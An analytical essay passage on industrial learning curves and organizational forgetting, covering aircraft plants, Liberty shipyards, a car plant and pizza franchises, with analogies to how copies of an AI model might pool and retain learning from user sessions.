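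Mishina concludes that the learning was in the production system. With better templates and procedures, parts fitted together with less rework. Managers divided the airplane into more subassemblies so more people could work on it without getting in each other's way, and a growing planning staff kept the parts moving. The average time an airplane spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

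Cumulative output was a poor measure of this learning. When Boeing cut production in 1944, labor per airframe rose to 21,357 hours by December, even though cumulative output was still growing. Mishina got a better fit by using the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far, together with the current rate of output. Once that peak was included, cumulative output added nothing to the fit. On this view, a plant learns when it has to do something it has never managed before, and it learns little from repeating last month's work.

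The evidence for that view is weaker than the good fit suggests. While production was expanding, the current rate and the record rate were almost equal, so only the months of cutback can distinguish their effects. During those months the plant was also converting to another bomber, the B-29, and Mishina acknowledges that the confusion could have hidden further learning. Lafond and colleagues found that the result did not hold in their larger collection of products. Ford's armored car, for example, kept getting cheaper to build after production fell.

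*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) tested a related idea on 61 aircraft plants. The military gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, and standard learning-curve regressions on these data show clear signs of reverse causation. This is also a problem for the aircraft series that Lafond and colleagues used, since demand could be independent of cost for the country as a whole but not for each plant. Ilzetzki therefore predicted the demand on each production line from how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants were producing. Whether the country needed more fighters or more bombers depended on the war, not on any one factory's performance.

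Estimated this way, a 1% increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The productivity measure accounted for capital and how intensively the plant used it, so the gain did not come just from running the machines for longer. Plants that had been working close to capacity at the start of the war gained 60% to 100% more than the others in the year after an increase in demand. Within six months, they had shifted about 10% of their production hours to outside feeder plants, while plants with slack did not outsource more. There is also suggestive evidence that busy plants with high demand were more likely to replace custom work with production lines. Every plant gained experience as it filled orders, but how much it improved depended heavily on whether managers had a pressing reason to look for improvements.

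Large gains of this kind need not raise productivity everywhere. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that output per combined unit of labor and capital in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. The war moved individual products down their learning curves, but it also forced factories to switch suddenly to products they had never made.

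### Plotting AI performance against use

Someone who wanted to measure learning from users might plot an AI product's error rate against the total number of sessions its users have had. Suppose the developer releases a new base model every year, trained with more computing power, and each one halves the error rate while the total number of sessions quadruples. On logarithmic axes, the plot will be a straight line with an exponent of 0.5, or a learning rate of 29%, even if the developer has never trained on any of the sessions.

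Better models would themselves cause some of the growth in sessions, since people use a product more when it works. Adding computing power or a time trend to the regression would not help much while everything grows exponentially. Just as fast welding looked efficient until the hulls cracked, a developer that measures performance by how often users accept the product's suggestions may see that measure improve while hidden mistakes become more common.

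Mistaking other improvements for learning can greatly overstate the benefit of pooling. If half of the exponent of 0.3 assumed earlier for a million copies comes from a trend in base models and computing power, full sharing leaves 12.6% of a lone copy's errors instead of 1.6%.

Unlike the Maritime Commission, an AI developer can isolate the effect of experience by training one copy of a base model on users' sessions and another on the same amount of other material, then testing both on the same new tasks. Any difference between them would come from the sessions, regardless of changes in computing power or user numbers.

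## Lockheed's TriStar and the shipyards: how fast organizations forget

Lockheed built the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, from 1970 to 1984. Output rose to 41 aircraft in 1974, fell to 6 in 1977 and then recovered. The cost of building a TriStar dropped below its price for a while but later rose above it again, even though Lockheed had built more of them by then. Benkard writes that the price rarely covered even the cost of building one more airplane. Lockheed gave up the program after losing several billion dollars.

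Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of direct labor for 238 of the 250 TriStars. The first 112 airplanes follow an ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 30%. Airplane 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a second peak at airplane 181 in March 1980. If the early curve had continued, airplane 181 would have taken about 22% fewer hours than airplane 112.

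A strike does not explain the rise in hours per airplane. Lockheed's machinists walked out for the last three months of 1977, when output was already very low, and hours peaked more than two years later. Lockheed also doesn't seem to have been paying idle workers to stay. If it had been, hours per airplane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again.

Benkard therefore replaced cumulative output with a knowledge stock that shrinks every month. Because low costs can bring in orders, he predicted output from factors Lockheed could not influence, such as world income and the price of oil. Allowing for forgetting accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in labor that Wright's formula had left unexplained. An estimated 96% of existing knowledge carried over each month, which leaves 61% after a year. The estimated learning rate was 36%, but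 this is the fall in labor when surviving experience doubles, and surviving experience is harder to double than cumulative output.

At that retention rate, a plant that kept building 41 airplanes a year would end up with a stock of experience equal to about 85 airplanes. At 6 a year, the stock would settle at 12.5, and each airplane would take more than three times as much labor as at 41. Lockheed didn't keep up either rate long enough to reach these levels, but they show how a slump in orders could undo years of progress. In Benkard's simulations, building a single version of the TriStar at 40 a year instead of 20 cuts average labor by 13%, whereas the pace would make no difference under Wright's formula.

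### A new version of the same airplane

In 1978 Lockheed introduced the TriStar 500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. The same plants built it alongside the older versions. Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience from one version counted toward the other (θ = 0.7), so the first 500 needed about 25% more labor than another airplane of the older type would have. If Lockheed had built both versions in equal numbers, each airplane would have needed about 11% more labor than if it had built only one version.

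The setback from the new version and the effects of the slump came at about the same time, so they are hard to separate. When Benkard assumed complete transfer, estimated retention fell from 0.96 to 0.95, because some of the extra labor on the new version was then attributed to forgetting.

*Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) argues that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed costs at McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80 airliner. With Kleiner, they compared the costs of the MD-80 and the TriStar before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal (Clement, *Is forgetting a problem?*, 2011).

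That comparison is a weak test because strikers come back to their old jobs, while many laid-off workers never return. Benkard's own estimates also imply a fairly small increase in labor per airplane, about 8%, after three months without production.

Their other, more serious objection is that disruptions to production may explain some of the cost increases attributed to forgetting. They built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded airliners, whose owners may demand parts from unfinished airplanes. The model closely tracked the MD-80's costs, including a rise while output was increasing. Parts are likely to run short when a factory speeds up, and the TriStar's hours peaked during a speedup. The researchers had no data on shortages for the TriStar, however, so they had to use a substitute measure. They found a smaller role for forgetting in the TriStar's case but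 did not rule it out.

### Thirteen Liberty shipyards

In their 1990 study, Argote, Beckman and Epple analyzed 13 of the yards that built Liberty ships. They used a production function much like Rapping's, with a knowledge stock in place of cumulative output:

monthly output = A_i × L^n × W^m × K^c

As before, L is hours worked and W is the number of ways. K is the yard's knowledge stock at the end of the previous month. The constant A_i differs from yard to yard and accounts for any lasting advantage, such as a better site. The exponents n, m and c measure how strongly output responds to labor, ways and knowledge.

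The best estimate was that a yard retained 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, half would be gone in under two and a half months, and only about 3% would be left after a year. The researchers found that labor turnover had no effect on productivity, though they had suspected it was the cause because the yards were constantly hiring and losing people.

They also looked for transfer between yards. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had, so they apparently benefited from what others had learned. But once a yard was running, it gained nothing measurable from ships built elsewhere, despite Admiral Vickery's visits to spread good ideas. *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* (Watkins, 2001) attributes the little transfer that did occur to improvements in design. A new yard can adopt a better design or layout before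 hiring anyone, while a working yard has to interrupt production to change. An AI developer has less of this problem, because it can shut down a running copy and start an updated one in its place.

The figure of 0.75 is open to doubt, even apart from the dispute over how much of the yards' improvement was learning. At that retention, more than two-thirds of the knowledge stock of a yard with steady output comes from the last four months, so K is little more than a measure of recent output. A yard may follow one good month with another simply because it has plenty of steel and half-finished hulls. That could make recent experience look more valuable than it was and old experience look worthless.

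Changes in what the yards built could have a similar effect. If a yard moves workers to an unfamiliar type of ship, its productivity may fall even though nobody has forgotten how to build the old type. Thompson's 2007 study used records detailed enough to control for the mix of ships, and it estimated that forgetting was far lower, possibly zero. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month, a range that includes Benkard's 4% for the TriStar.

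### Tanks and other contrary evidence

American armored vehicles provide another test, because the army cut its orders sharply after the Vietnam War. If factories forget, prices should have risen as orders shrank. Watkins compared this prediction with Wright's formula, which assumes no forgetting, for the M-113 personnel carrier, the M-60 tank and the later Abrams tank, treating changes of model as shifts in the curve. The M-113 and the Abrams both had learning rates of about 9%, and their prices fitted best when he assumed that nothing was forgotten. Wright's formula also predicted price changes between orders better than a formula with forgetting.

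For the M-60, the best fit was no retention. Watkins considers this consistent with an ordinary learning curve, but the M-60's price showed almost no learning, so there was hardly anything to forget. The other two vehicles are better evidence, but still limited, because Watkins analyzed prices instead of labor hours and changes of model accounted for most of the variation. Treating each new model as a shift in the curve could also have hidden some forgetting.

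*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) found no evidence of knowledge depreciation in ten years of weekly data from a factory making high-technology hardware. Two of its researchers, Epple and Argote, had also worked on the original shipyard estimate. They warn that workers sometimes apply habits from one product to another where they do not fit, and that a study which ignores this can mistake it for forgetting.

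There is also evidence of some forgetting outside aircraft and shipbuilding. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and finds that forgetting reduced the gains. According to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*, forgetting affected 16% of the gains from autonomous learning, which comes from repetition alone.

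| Study | Setting | Monthly retention | Share left after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty shipyards | 0.75 | 3% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it | Liberty shipyards | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | TriStar airliner | 0.96 | 61% |
| Watkins | M-113 and Abrams | 1 | All |
| Egelman and colleagues | High-technology hardware | No measurable loss | No measurable loss |

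A loss of 25% a month is therefore no longer credible as a general figure, and it is doubtful even for the shipyards. A loss of a few percent a month is plausible where the work depends on manual skill and many workers leave. At some factories, researchers have detected no loss. For the million copies considered earlier, raising monthly retention from 0.75 to 0.96 lifts the ceiling on their knowledge from 4 months of output to 25. With a learning exponent of 0.3, their error rate would eventually be about 42% lower.

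### Why organizations forget

Individual workers lose skills they do not use. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back after gaps of up to 114 days. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how fast they had learned. Airliner workers have time to forget, since they may spend four weeks on one assembly before starting the next. A stored model would not lose skills this way, because its weights stay the same when it is not in use, although later training can damage old abilities.

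Turnover removes experience even if everyone who stays has a perfect memory. At Lockheed, a union agreement made each departure more disruptive. Senior workers could claim a better job when one opened up, or take a junior worker's job during layoffs, and the displaced worker could then take someone else's. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

The usual formula for the knowledge stock cannot separate turnover from fading skills, because it gives the experience of people who have left the same weight as that of people who stayed. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, solved this problem with records of individual paramedics on ambulance runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They let the company retain a share λ of the experience of those who stay and a share γ (gamma) of the experience of those who leave.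 If new hires learn as usefully as veterans, then

share of forgetting due to turnover = (λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

For example, if λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, the company loses 30% of a departing worker's experience, including 10 percentage points that would have faded anyway. Turnover then accounts for two-thirds of the loss, which matches David and Brachet's finding that turnover did twice as much harm as fading skills. The shipyard study found no effect of turnover, but this is weak evidence that turnover doesn't matter, because the study had no records of what individual workers knew. A stored model keeps whatever is already in its weights, but shutting down a copy still destroys anything it has learned and not yet saved.

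Organizations also lose records, or never make them. Argote gives the example of Steinway, which decided to bring back a discontinued piano and found it had no records or blueprints for it. The missing documents may not have mattered much while the piano was in production, because the people building it knew what to do. An AI developer could have the same trouble if it deleted its records of users' sessions, perhaps for privacy. The old model would still work, but the developer could not use those sessions to train its replacement.

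Finally, knowledge can become obsolete when the work changes. Watkins notes that new grades of steel make old welding methods useless. Similarly, part of the Lockheed workers' experience lost its value when the TriStar 500 arrived, even if they remembered all of it. Small changes do less damage to people who understand the job. Watkins observed that in army plants, moving a hole or changing its size hardly slowed an experienced machine operator, while minor changes of any kind were likely to disrupt beginners.

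A stored model's knowledge would become obsolete. After a change in tax law, every copy would keep applying the old rules until the developer retrained the model or gave it the new ones. If 4% of what the copies had learned went out of date each month, their useful knowledge could never exceed 25 months' worth of experience, the same ceiling as at Lockheed, even if the developer stored every weight perfectly.

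## A car assembly plant: whether knowledge sits in people, tools or routines

When a worker leaves, what an organization loses depends on where it keeps its knowledge. A departing mechanic takes some knowledge with them, but better tools stay in the plant, and so does a better order of work if other people follow it. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied where knowledge was kept at one American car assembly plant. They followed nearly 200,000 cars through one model year, from August to July. The plant's computers tracked several hundred operations on each car, sometimes including the force a wrench applied to a bolt, and recorded which operations went wrong.

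The plant was in effect starting over. The carmaker had just redesigned the car for the first time in six model years, rearranged the assembly line, bought new equipment and given related tasks to teams whose members rotated through them. The equipment then stayed essentially the same for the whole year, so new machinery cannot explain the improvement the way it could at Calship. The researchers counted defects instead of costs because cost depended largely on the speed of the line, which depended more on demand and holidays than on know-how.

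Cars averaged about 70 defects each in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later, and about 10 by the end of the model year. The learning exponent was 0.28 in the weekly data and 0.30 in the daily data. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold over those eight weeks, so with an exponent of 0.3, defects should fall from 70 to about 18.

This burst of production also helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, which is impossible when output grows at a constant rate. When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend, the estimated effect of experience became slightly stronger, and the trend was toward more defects.

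Defect counts seem to have fallen because the cars were better built, not because workers stopped reporting problems or let hidden faults through, as some wartime welders had. The company also audited 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, giving 1 point for an uneven gap beside the hood and 20 for headlights that did not turn on. Average audit scores fell by about 70% within eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest. Cars with more recorded defects also had higher warranty costs, by about 48 cents per defect.

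The evidence of forgetting is weaker. Estimated retention was 0.965 a week, or about 86% a month, and the daily data imply only about 72% a month. Both figures are lower than Benkard's for the TriStar. But the weekly estimate is too imprecise to rule out no forgetting at all, and a simple time trend fitted the daily data almost as well. Defects were highest on Mondays, as one might expect if people forget over the weekend, but two days of forgetting at the estimated rate would produce a gap of only about 1%, and the actual gap was about 6%.

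### New workers on the same line

Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift. To prepare, its workers spent a week watching first-shift workers at the stations they would take over. According to Chicago Booth, where Syverson teaches, he believes the second shift was probably less experienced on average than the first, because seniority largely determined who worked which shift and most senior workers chose the first.

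The newcomers made fewer defects than the first shift from the beginning. Over the year their rate averaged 5% to 10% lower, although the gap narrowed. If all the learning had been in the first shift's workers, the newcomers would have started near 70 defects per car and improved along the same curve.

The new workers could have learned some of this by watching. But they would have had to absorb in one week what the first shift had taken nearly two months to learn, and watching alone would not explain why they did better. Part of their early lead may have come from a temporary setback on the first shift, whose defects ran about 15% above its own learning curve while the second shift was increasing output. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant had moved resources from fixing the first shift's errors to starting the second shift. Even if the two shifts were about equal, the new workers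 had skipped almost the entire learning curve, so most of the useful knowledge must have been in what the shifts shared, such as the line, the arrangement of tools, the procedures and the managers.

Defects also tended to occur at the same stations on both shifts. Early in the year, a fifth of the stations accounted for about 90% of all defects. In a typical week, about 63% of the worst fifth of stations on the first shift were also among the worst fifth on the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Levitt and colleagues count this as further evidence that knowledge was not only in the workers. This evidence is less convincing than the second shift's strong start, because an awkward job causes mistakes no matter who does it, even if all the knowledge is in the workers. A bad batch of parts could also affect both shifts in the same week.

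If particular people held the knowledge, defects should have risen when those people stayed home, as many did around the opening of deer season. Defects did rise, but not by much. When a department had twice as many absences, it had about 11% more defects. The researchers calculated that holding absences at the level of the plant's better periods would have lowered average defects by only about 1%.

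But absences are a mild test of how much individuals matter. Team members knew one another's tasks and could cover for someone who was away, and the missing worker usually came back with the same skills. Permanent departures are more damaging, as they were among the Mississippi paramedics. The small effect of absences shows that the plant didn't rely heavily on any one person on a given day, but replacing whole teams might still have done harm.

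### Whiteboards and fixes

Much of the knowledge still came from the workers. Each team handled five consecutive operations and wrote down problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers visited and decided with the team which problems were worth fixing. A fix might involve moving the tools at a station or regrouping the operations. Anyone who worked there afterward benefited, even if they had never heard of the problem. In the published version of the study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that although the knowledge reached the plant through workers, they did not retain most of it themselves.

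This is largely induced learning, the kind that comes from deliberate effort. Levitt and colleagues raise the possibility that cumulative output did not cause the improvement. A company may sensibly run a new line slowly at first and speed up as it solves problems. Output and quality would then rise together because of the work spent on those problems. On that view, a plant that built the same number of cars but where no one read the whiteboards would have learned much less.

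Over the year, the plant got better at preventing defects but not at keeping one defect from causing others. A defect on one car led on average to about a tenth of a defect on the next, perhaps because a worker who stopped to repair the first had less time for the second. Smaller effects continued for at least 15 cars. These effects were just as large at the end of the year as at the beginning.

### New models for the same workers

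Seventeen weeks after production of Model 1 began, the plant introduced a second version of the car, Model 2, and thirteen weeks later a third. All three had similar frames, engines and transmissions, but each needed its own parts and assembly procedures. By the time Model 2 arrived, defects on Model 1 had fallen by 85%. Model 2 started with a much higher defect rate than Model 1 had by then, even though the same people were building it in the same plant.

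Model 2 caught up with Model 1 on defects per car in four weeks, although it started seventeen weeks later and had lower weekly output, so the plant had built far fewer of it. Unless Model 2 was easier to build, much of the experience with Model 1 must have carried over. Model 2 had also never had as many defects per car as Model 1 had at first. Model 3 did not catch up, and averaged about 16 defects per car during its last twelve weeks, compared with about 8 for the others. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, having twice the defects corresponds to having a tenth of the effective experience.

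Model 3's introduction also increased defects in Model 1, by almost 30% while Model 3's output was building up, but not in Model 2. Model 3 was a specialized version of Model 1, which suggests that similar products do not always help one another. Levitt and colleagues think Model 3's problems drew away more of the resources that had kept Model 1's defects down.

They also interpret the setbacks as a sign that the knowledge was not simply in individual workers, but the setbacks alone don't establish this. A worker's skill at fitting one dashboard may be useless for another, just as a tool rack arranged for one car may be wrong for the next. The setbacks with new models show that much of the plant's knowledge was specific to a product. The second shift is better evidence of where that knowledge was held.

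### The truck plant

Levitt and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much each shift learned from the other once both were running, because the two shifts' outputs rose together. Earlier studies of truck production had tried to measure this transfer. In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) used records from a plant that ran one shift for several months before adding a second. Both shifts used the same technology, so if the technology held all the knowledge, the new shift should have started with all of it. A substantial part of the knowledge carried over, but not all of it, and transfer between the shifts was still only partial after both were running.

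*An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) examined the same questions, and also whether the shifts learned at different speeds. Levitt and colleagues cite it as finding transfer across shifts similar to what they found.

The two plants' results are closer than they sound, because a learning curve hides a good deal of lost experience. Let φ (phi) be the share of the first shift's knowledge stock with which a new shift starts. If the shifts are otherwise alike,

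new shift's error rate / first shift's error rate = φ^(−b)

With b = 0.3, a shift that starts with 80% of the knowledge makes 7% more errors than one that starts with all of it, and a shift that starts with half makes 23% more. A new shift can therefore perform almost as well as an established one even when a noticeable part of the knowledge has stayed with the original workers.

Incomplete transfer is also more informative than complete transfer about where knowledge is stored. If a new shift using the same machines performs worse than the established one, the machines did not hold all the knowledge. Equal performance is harder to interpret, because the knowledge could be in the machines or the established workers could have taught it very effectively.

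### Which knowledge moves

*Knowledge Transfer* (Argote and Ingram, 2000), an influential account of where organizations hold knowledge, distinguishes people, tasks and tools, and the ways they combine. A company can move a skilled painter or a spray gun to another workshop. A painting routine is harder to move because it combines certain people, a sequence of steps and particular equipment, and it may fail if the new workshop differs in any of these. The paper therefore predicts that such combinations will be the hardest knowledge to transfer. Those that involve people should move more easily within a firm than between firms, because people in the same firm are more alike. A firm could then spread a good routine internally while competitors struggle to copy it.

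The car plant is consistent with this account, but it is an easy case. The second shift's workers came to the line where the knowledge already was, so it did not have to move. Moving it to another site is harder. When Models 2 and 3 arrived, the people and the building stayed the same but the tasks changed, and some of the old combinations no longer fitted.

The account's weakness is that one can blame almost any failed transfer on a poor fit after the fact. A stricter test would classify the products in advance by how much they differ. Egelman and colleagues came close to such a test at the high-technology hardware factory where they found no forgetting. The factory made five generations of its main product, along with smaller quantities of physically quite different products. Knowledge moved readily from older to newer generations of the main product, but they found no significant transfer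 between the main product and the others.

Similarity did not always help. Productivity fell when the factory had to make many small variations for particular buyers. This drop and the trouble that Model 3 caused for Model 1 suggest that near-identical tasks can divide people's attention or lead them to apply the wrong habits. Egelman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schilling and others in which people learned faster from a mixture of related tasks than from identical or unrelated ones.

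### Groups that train together

A group can hold knowledge that no single member has in full. In what psychologists call transactive memory, members specialize in remembering different things and know whom to ask for the rest. Liang and colleagues (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested its effect by teaching people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained together stayed together, while those who had trained alone joined new groups.

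Liang and colleagues report that the groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. If radio-building skill were purely individual, and both forms of training taught individuals equally well, the two kinds of group should have done about equally well. Training together might also have helped by making people more comfortable with one another. The researchers analyzed videotapes for such alternative explanations and concluded that transactive memory explained most of the benefit. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they did not vary transactive memory independently of the training. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field studies have consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive memory.

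This seems hard to reconcile with the car plant, where newcomers matched the first shift immediately. They could probably do so because an assembly line already settles who does what. Each station has its own tools and operations, and a new worker can see where to stand. The people building radios had to divide up the work themselves, so it helped to know who was good at which part. A group's shared memory should matter most where no assembly line or written procedure replaces it.

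### New copies and new tasks

Adding a shift at the plant is like adding a copy of an AI model to a job that other copies already do, while introducing a new car model is like giving the existing copies a new job.

| Change at the plant | What stayed the same | Effect on defects | Nearest AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second shift | The car, line and procedures | As low as the first shift's from the start | A new copy on the same job |
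| Models 2 and 3 | The workers and most of the line | High at first; Model 3 stayed at twice the others' rate | Existing copies on a new job |
| Absent workers | The car, line and most of each team | Slightly higher | Shutting down some copies |

A developer can start another copy with everything in the weights, but the car plant achieved nearly the same result with ordinary people. The exponent of 0.3 used earlier for a million copies therefore matches that of a workplace where knowledge transfer between shifts was already almost complete. Exact copying could have saved the plant the week of watching and the three weeks the second shift needed to build up its output, but there is little reason to think it would have made the learning curve much steeper.

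Copying an AI system should help more where skilled people hold knowledge that they cannot write down. But until it reaches the shared notes or weights, what a copy discovers during a session is more like a problem that only one worker on the line has noticed. A million copies could fill the shared notes very quickly, but a person or another AI system would still have to decide which entries were right and which fixes were worth making.

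The plant's new car models, like the TriStar 500 aircraft, suggest that pooling experience across jobs has limits. An AI model trained on a very broad range of material may start a new job with a smaller disadvantage. But adding jobs could still slow improvement on the old ones if the same developers have to check results and prepare training data for all of them.

A developer can also copy a whole group, which no factory can do with a team of workers. If three AI agents have divided up a job and kept records of which one handles what, the developer can copy all three and their records. The new group would start with its division of labor in place, as if its members had trained together. This would add little on an assembly line, but it could matter a great deal when a group has to decide for itself who does what.

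## Pizza stores: how knowledge moves between sites

The car plant's second shift started on a production line that already worked. In a business with many sites, a lesson learned at one site has to reach the others before it can help them, and there was almost no measurable transfer between working Liberty shipyards. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for such transfer in a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. All the stores were franchises of the same corporation, run by independent owners under its brand. Ten franchisees owned the 36 stores, so some stores shared an owner as well as the brand.

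Unit costs fell significantly as the stores gained experience, but what they had learned decayed rapidly. Experience at one store lowered costs at other stores with the same owner. Darr and colleagues found no such benefit for stores with different owners.

The transfer formula given earlier had one θ for all other sites. These results call for two:

experience gained from other stores = θ_same × (output of the owner's other stores) + θ_other × (output of other owners' stores)

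In the pizza stores, θ_same was above zero, but θ_other was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average owner had 3.6 stores. If all stores were equally busy and shared all their experience with other stores with the same owner, a store in a group of average size would draw on 3.6 stores' worth of experience. Sharing across all 36 stores would give it ten times as much. With a learning exponent of 0.3, that would halve the part of the cost that depends on learning, but experience would not eliminate other costs, such as ingredients.

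Managers who work for the same owner can phone one another, attend the same meetings and fill in at one another's stores, and the owner profits when a lesson from one store improves another. Two franchisees who might compete for the same customers have less reason to talk. But costs could also fall together at stores with the same owner even if none of them learned from another. For example, the owner might start weighing the toppings at every store in the same month, which would save money at all of them.

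Common ownership isn't always enough to move knowledge between sites. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* (Kalnins and Mayer, 2004) examined failures among pizza restaurants in Texas. Restaurants were more likely to survive if their owner already had experience in the area, but the owner's experience in distant areas did not help. The experience of the franchisor, the company that licenses the brand, also helped only when it was local. Kalnins and Mayer had expected the franchisor's distant experience to help too, because franchisors typically write down what they learn. Some of the local advantage may have come from choosing better sites, which would help a restaurant survive even if its staff learned nothing from the owner's other restaurants.

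### New staff and diluted experience

Pizza stores have high staff turnover, which is a natural explanation for the rapid decay. According to López and Suñé's *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, Darr and colleagues suggested this explanation but could not confirm it. López and Suñé looked for clearer evidence at a company that processed salted codfish. Workers there cut the fish with a fast mechanical saw, and beginners worked slowly for fear of injury. For about a year, López and Suñé recorded who worked each shift. The equipment and layout stayed the same, but the staff changed as the company hired temporary workers to meet seasonal demand.

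López and Suñé measured experience as shifts worked in the job, capped at 100. Adding five complete beginners to three veterans lowers average experience from 100 to 37.5, even though the veterans have forgotten nothing. They found that productivity fell when new workers diluted the line's experience in this way. Adding copies of an AI model would not have this effect.

### Why good practices stay put inside one firm

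Even willing colleagues often fail to pass on what they know. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, notes that General Motors struggled to move manufacturing practices between its divisions. Otherwise comparable units of the same company often differed in performance by a factor of two, and occasionally ten. Managers tended to blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or reluctance to use anything "not invented here." Szulanski compared this explanation with several others.

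Eight companies took part in the full survey, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. They picked practices that needed many people to coordinate their work, such as software development procedures. For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the unit that already used the practice, one to the unit adopting it and one to a third party. The 271 replies covered 122 transfers of 38 practices.

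The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and five kinds of difficulty, which included missed deadlines and budgets as well as problems at each stage of the transfer. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method that gives every item a weight and adds up each side:

barrier score = u₁ × (barrier 1) + … + u₉ × (barrier 9)

difficulty score = v₁ × (difficulty 1) + … + v₅ × (difficulty 5)

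The method sets the weights u and v to maximize the correlation between the two scores. Here the correlation reached 0.87. Because all the items are on a common scale, a barrier with a larger weight contributes more to the score.

The recipient's lack of capacity to absorb the practice had the largest weight, 0.53. That capacity depends largely on what the recipient's people already know. Uncertainty about why the practice worked had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units had a weight of 0.33. Lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

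Contrary to expectation, recipients that were good at making new practices routine had more trouble with the transfer. Szulanski suggests that they may also have held on firmly to their old routines, which they first had to unlearn. The survey took place only four to eight months after the recipients began using the new practice.

Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski left out one measure of difficulty, he could use 142, and the same three barriers had the largest weights. But the sample was too small to estimate the smaller weights reliably.

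The study probably understates how much motivation matters. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to do so. If nearly everyone was willing, differences in willingness could not explain much. Abandoned transfers were hard to find, and a unit that never asked for help would not appear at all. Szulanski also counts a poor relationship as a knowledge barrier because it makes asking questions harder, but two units may be distant because neither wants to help the other. The results are good evidence that willingness is not enough to transfer a practice, but much weaker evidence about competing franchisees, who may not be willing in the first place.

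### Four steps from one store to another

A lesson from one store can help another only if someone notices and records it, the record reaches the other store, and the lesson fits there. A recipe can get through all four steps fairly easily. Pizza Marketplace's *Localization equals innovation for pizza franchisors* (2009) describes a bacon cheeseburger pizza that started with a Pizza Inn franchisee and became one of the chain's best sellers. Managers can see from sales figures that a pizza is popular, and other cooks can make it from a recipe card. In this case, the chain could pass the idea from one owner to others. A recipe may still not suit every store, because tastes vary by region. Jalapeños, for example, sold especially well in Texas.

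A better way to run the kitchen on a Friday night is harder to pass on, and it is probably no one's job to write it down. The manager may not notice that the staff are doing anything unusual, or may credit a new schedule for a smooth evening when the real reason was that fewer orders came in.

Each step loses some lessons, so the transfer term is roughly the product of the shares that get through:

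θ ≈ noticed × recorded × delivered × fits

The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates. They assume that software makes recording and delivery perfect and leaves the other two steps unchanged.

| Step | Stores | AI copies | What software changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices the lesson | 50% | 50% | Little, unless results are easy to check |
| Someone records it | 40% | 100% | Logs can keep the whole session |
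| It reaches the other site | 30% | 100% | Copying notes or weights is fast and exact |
| It fits there | 50% | 50% | Little, where customers' needs differ |
| All four steps | 3% | 25% | |

Raising θ from 0.03 to 0.25 gives each member of a large group about eight times as much useful experience. With an exponent of 0.3, the error rate falls by nearly half. After that, further improvement in transfer has to come from noticing more lessons or finding more places where they fit.

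Software also lowers two of Szulanski's three main barriers. Copies of the same model have the same background knowledge, so a copy that receives a lesson should be about as able to use it as the copy that learned it. They also have no strained relationships with one another. The third barrier, uncertainty about causes, is harder to remove. Suppose one copy settles an insurance dispute unusually well after forty messages. The log contains every message, but a developer can't tell from it whether the outcome depended on the third message, the order of the offers or the customer's good mood. If a task can be repeated, as with a failed piece of code, the developer can run it with and without a particular step, but the dispute can't be rerun with the same customer under the same conditions.

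In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski (2004) analyzed 122 transfers within companies and found that, contrary to their expectation, practices were harder to move across borders when they had been adapted to the new site. People who do not know why a practice works may remove a part it needs. The causation could also run the other way, because people have more reason to change a practice that is already giving them trouble.

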